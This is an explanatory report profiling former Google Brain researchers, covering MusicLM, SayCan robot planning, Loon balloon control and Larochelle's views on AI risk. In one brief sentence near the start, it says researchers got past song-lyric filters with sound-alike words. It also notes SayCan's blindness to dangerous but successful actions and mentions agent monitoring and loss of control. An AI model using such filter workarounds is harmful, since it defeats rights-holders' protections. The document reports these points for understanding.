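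The researchers warned that people could use MusicLM to misappropriate creative work, and that it would reflect biases in its training data. They wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". Google opened MusicLM to public testers about four months later.

Even now, few developers of music systems measure how much those systems copy from their training data, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Outside researchers have found that copying increases as training sets shrink. They have also got past song lyric filters by typing different words that sound like the originals.

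### Eck on artists and attribution

Eck's field has grown from generating piano tunes and cat drawings to generating realistic video. He leads Google DeepMind's research on generated images, video, 3D, music and audio, according to his Google Research staff profile, *Douglas Eck*. The Syncreate Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity* describes him as research co-lead of the group behind Veo (video), Imagen (images) and Lyria (music). Google still listed Veo and Lyria among its models in November 2026.

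In public, Eck mostly discusses AI as a tool for artists. Google's *From prompting to directing*, an interview on a marketing site, is about giving people more control than a typed request allows. In Google DeepMind's *AI: Your New Creative Muse?* (2024), a podcast episode with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he also discussed the problems of AI-generated content and attribution. Google published both interviews and sells these tools, so one would not expect his harshest criticism of the tools there.

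His research has also touched on misuse. In 2019 he and three colleagues published *Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text*, which tested whether people and software could recognize machine writing. Passages of several sentences fooled trained readers more than 30% of the time. The generation settings that best fooled people also left statistical traces that software could find, so neither kind of check was enough alone. Language models have improved so much since then that the figures are mainly of historical interest.

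### Vanhoucke's route from speech to robots

Vanhoucke joined Google in 2007, after working on speech recognition and visual search elsewhere. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Vincent Vanhoucke*, he helped build the deep learning system behind Google Voice Search, the first to run in a product at large scale. At Brain he worked on DistBelief, TensorFlow and the Inception image classifiers, one of which Samy Bengio and his co-authors fooled with printed pictures. He then founded the robotics team. By 2020 he was directing Google's robotics research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Vincent Vanhoucke*.

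A robot has to practice because it can't learn everything from text and pictures on the web. Practice takes time and can break things, so the team also trained robots in simulation. In a 2018 study of grasping that Vanhoucke co-wrote, simulated practice reduced the number of real examples the robot needed by a factor of up to 50. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper on a table tennis robot whose developers used simulation partly to prevent damage in the real world.

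### SayCan

By 2022 a language model could explain how to clean up a spill, but it had no information about a particular robot's abilities or surroundings, so it might recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that had none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), which Vanhoucke wrote with dozens of colleagues, introduced a method called SayCan to address this problem.

The robot starts with a menu of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking one up. When someone makes a request, the language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step. A second program, called a value function, estimates from the robot's view of the scene how likely each skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two:

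score = P(useful next step | request and steps so far) × P(success | current scene)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model scores picking up a sponge at 0.6 and finding one at 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the value function scores picking one up at 0.1 and finding one at 0.9. Multiplying each pair of scores gives 0.06 for picking up a sponge and 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan adds that step to the record and repeats the calculation until the best option is to stop.

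The researchers tested SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable series of steps for 84% of them and the robot completed 74%. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning declined much less than execution. When the researchers removed the value function, only 67% of the plans were suitable. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a weaker language model, lowered the mock-kitchen results to 70% and 61%, which means that a better language model could improve a robot without any new practice.

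According to the paper, SayCan inherits the biases and limitations of its language model. SayCan also has a physical safety gap, because its value function estimates only whether an action will succeed, and a dangerous action can succeed. If the robot's list of skills included putting a metal can in a microwave, and the robot was good at it, the value function would give the action a high score. SayCan's short list of kitchen skills kept this risk small, but a robot with more freedom needs a separate check on the consequences of its actions.

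Newer systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics models, have some of that freedom because they can turn images and instructions directly into movements instead of choosing from a fixed set. Vanhoucke signed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI long before this work.

Vanhoucke is now a Distinguished Engineer at Waymo, according to his Google profile. His entry in The Org, a directory of company staff, dates the move to June 2024, but that date is less certain because the directory is a weaker source than the profile.

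## What did Hugo Larochelle run in Montreal, and what does he say about AI risk now?

Hugo Larochelle ran Google Brain's Montreal office, whereas Le, Eck and Vanhoucke each ran one line of research. His researchers worked on subjects as different as birdsong and balloon navigation. He has been scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute, since September 2025. All his known comments on AI's risks come from that period, and most concern false information and the news business.

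### Why Google went to Montreal

Google announced the Montreal group on November 21, 2016, and named Larochelle, then a researcher at Twitter, as its head. The company also pledged $4.5 million over three years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, the University of Montreal laboratory that became Mila, according to *Google Adds More Brainpower to Artificial Intelligence Research Unit in Canada* (Vanian, 2016). Part of the money would pay for research by the laboratory's head, Yoshua Bengio.

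Montreal's researchers attracted Google to the city. Shibl Mourad, Google's head of engineering in Montreal, wrote that the University of Montreal and McGill University together had more than 150 deep learning researchers, counting students, and called this the greatest academic concentration in the world. The Canadian government had just granted $213 million to the city's universities and laboratories, so public money was helping to train people Google could recruit.

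Larochelle had written his doctorate under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, worked with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and taught at the University of Sherbrooke. He had also co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning start-up that Twitter bought in 2015.

His own research was on how networks can learn with few labels or none. Mila's *Hugo Larochelle*, a staff profile, credits him with work on denoising autoencoders, networks that receive a deliberately damaged piece of data and learn to restore the original. To do that, a network has to learn how the parts of the data usually fit together, and nobody needs to label anything. He also helped popularize models that break the probability of a whole item, such as an image, into a chain of smaller predictions:

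P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts of the item in a fixed order, and the network learns to predict each part from the ones before it. Today's chatbots produce text on the same principle.

At Google, Larochelle managed independent researchers pursuing many different ideas, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. He said the experience would shape how he led Mila, where he saw it as his job to "nudge" researchers in interesting directions. The office's balloon work is a good example of how much a group could do under such a manager.

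### Steering a balloon that can only go up and down

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, about twice as high as passenger planes fly. The balloons could only drift with the wind and rise or sink by changing the amount of air they carried as ballast. To serve people in one place, a balloon had to stay within about 50 km of a point on the ground.

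A balloon can measure the wind only where it is and where it has just been, so it must rely on forecasts for every other height. Its pump runs on solar power by day and batteries at night. There are also too many possible routes to check. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020) calculated that choosing among three options every three minutes for two days gives 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of decisions, roughly a 1 followed by 458 zeros.

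Candido was Loon's chief technology officer. He and Marc Bellemare, who led the Montreal office's reinforcement learning team, worked with six others to train a controller by trial and error. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2020.

Their method was a form of Q-learning. For each situation s and action a (rise, sink or do nothing), a network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the balloon can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterward. Training adjusts the estimates until they agree with each other:

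Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is any action available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In flight, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. The team used a version that predicts a range of possible total rewards instead of one average, which suits balloon flight because the wind is uncertain.

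The controller earned the most reward when the balloon was inside the 50 km circle. Outside it, the reward halved with every 100 km the balloon strayed, according to *how to drive a balloon*, so steering back toward the circle increased the reward even when the balloon was far off course.

The researchers trained the controller for tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Osprey explains in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that they added random variations to the wind data, which exposed the controller to many plausible winds. They also put a safety layer around the network to keep it from flying the balloon dangerously.

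### What the flights showed

The first real test, over Peru in July 2019, compared one balloon using the learned controller with a nearby one using StationSeeker, the system Loon's engineers had refined for years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. With only one pair of balloons, the difference could easily have been luck, so the team then flew several balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, nearly 3,000 flight hours in all. They chose a spot on the equator where StationSeeker was known to do very well.

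The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. *How to drive a balloon* reports an improvement of 7%. AI Business reports a much larger gap, 55.1% of the time in range versus 40.5%, or about 3.5 extra hours a day. The larger gap probably comes from simulation, since the Pacific site favored the older system.

StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, overshoot it and turn back. The learned controller let the balloon stay anywhere inside the circle, which left more power for when it needed to move. Loon adopted the learned controller for normal operations but shut down in 2021.

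Osprey, an atmospheric scientist at Oxford, called the study a big advance, because reinforcement learning's earlier successes had mostly been in games where the program had all the relevant information. But he doubted that the controller would do as well away from the equator. Winds at the equator blow in different directions at different heights for months at a time, and disturbances from higher latitudes had probably made the Pacific test easier.

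In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) outperformed the learned controller in simulation with one that needs no training. Their controller uses a physical model of the balloon to plan 12 hours ahead, follows the plan for 72 minutes, and then makes a new one. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, it stayed in range 39.4% of the time, against 31.8% for the learned controller, with the same information about the wind. These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2020 because the conditions differed. The new controller needed about 120 times as much computing per step, but each step still took only 0.13 seconds. The learned controller did better only when wind forecast errors were more than about three times their usual size.

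The *Nature* study showed that, in the real stratosphere, a learned controller could beat rules written by experienced engineers. But the team had never compared the controller with a strong planner, so the study did not show that learning was the best way to steer a balloon.

### Larochelle's part in it

Larochelle was not one of the study's eight authors. When Brain released a public version of the simulator, Greaves and Castro (2022) thanked him in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, along with Hinton and the rest of the Montreal team, but did not list him among the people who had built it. Candido said the project began with old friends and colleagues who wanted to work together again, and that Google's researchers were free to work across Alphabet.

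Larochelle ran the office where this happened, and that kind of freedom depends partly on who is in charge. Bellemare, Candido and their co-authors deserve the credit for the science.

### Leaving Google for Mila

After the 2023 merger, Larochelle led Google DeepMind's research in Montreal. He told Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*, that Google had become more reluctant to publish its research and to work with universities. He found this understandable given how hard companies were competing to sell AI, but the "misalignment" with his own interest in open science was part of why he left.

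His complaint was about openness, which fits his record. He co-founded a research journal and served on the boards of three major AI conferences, according to *Hugo Larochelle*, a profile from CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that helps fund his work. He did not present the move as a protest over safety.

Mila (2025) announced Larochelle's appointment on September 2. He is often called Yoshua Bengio's successor, though Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, held the post for a few months between them. Larochelle now sets the direction of research at the institute, which has more than 1,500 researchers, and helps with fundraising and with programs that turn research into companies.

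### What he has said about risk

In an interview about the appointment, Larochelle told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely. BetaKit did not report which aspects he meant. He called AI "a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy" and welcomed the Canadian government's new interest in promoting it.

He has a commercial interest in the wider use of AI that he recommends. He is scientific lead at Adaption Labs, an AI company, and advises two start-ups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. Mila also has industrial partners and helps its researchers found companies. He may well have held the same opinion without these ties.

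Larochelle was much more specific in a speech about AI and journalism on Parliament Hill in Ottawa on November 6, 2025. According to a summary by the event's organizer, World Press Freedom Canada (2025), he compared AI to an intern whose work needs close supervision and plenty of fact-checking. He said AI systems still produced false information and had trouble judging sources. One had mistaken a satirical article from *The Onion* for real news.

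Because of those weaknesses, he expected AI to assist journalists more than replace them. Le expects AI agents to replace many programmers, but that is a different job, so the two men hardly disagree.

Larochelle also worried about how AI affects the press from outside. Search engines used to send readers to news sites, which earned money from advertising and subscriptions. When a search engine answers with an AI summary instead, fewer people click, and the publisher that paid for the reporting earns nothing from those who don't. He said that investigating and presenting facts was very costly, and called it "obviously a legitimate concern" if all the money went to summarizing them. Google, which he had recently left, is one of the companies that show such summaries.

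He also warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. They can deceive people directly, but they also create what researchers call the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Larochelle proposed teaching the public much more about AI, which would help people doubt fakes but might also make them readier to doubt real recordings.

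Later that month he told Hemmadi that universities should work on things industry neglects, such as training models with much less energy and applying AI to health and the environment. One of his own projects uses drone images to identify and count trees, which could help check whether forests planted to absorb carbon exist.

In September 2026 he was a guest on a podcast. The host's summary also mentions independent evaluators working inside the large laboratories and the monitoring of autonomous agents, two subjects closer to the debate about advanced AI. The summary is in the host's words, so it doesn't show how strongly Larochelle feels about either. Monitoring agents could help prevent loss of control, but it is also ordinary good practice against bugs and fraud. As far as is known, Larochelle has not said publicly how likely he thinks AI is to cause human extinction.

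Some of his recent research also relates to safety. Mila's profile lists a study on making language models less likely to produce toxic text, in a way that is harder for attackers to undo. Another study uses AI models' performance on tasks to estimate how long those tasks would take a person, and uses the estimates to forecast how quickly models will manage longer tasks. Neither study shows how dangerous he expects AI to become.

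### Larochelle and Yoshua Bengio

Larochelle's former supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, has stated his view of AI risk much more clearly. In an interview with the news agency AFP, which BNN Bloomberg published as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He said that AI might eventually be able to act in the physical world without needing people, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany awarded it $300 million in September 2026.

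There is no sign of a quarrel between them. Bengio, who had moved into an advisory role at Mila, praised Larochelle's "rigour, creativity and vision" when the institute appointed him. Their jobs also lead them to talk about different things, since Bengio runs a safety organization and Larochelle runs an institute whose work includes medicine, ecology and start-ups. Larochelle emphasizes adoption more than Bengio does, but that doesn't show how far he shares Bengio's fears.

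In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio trained Larochelle, who had already left Google for other reasons. In the letter, Bengio admits that he played down warnings about AI risk for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out.
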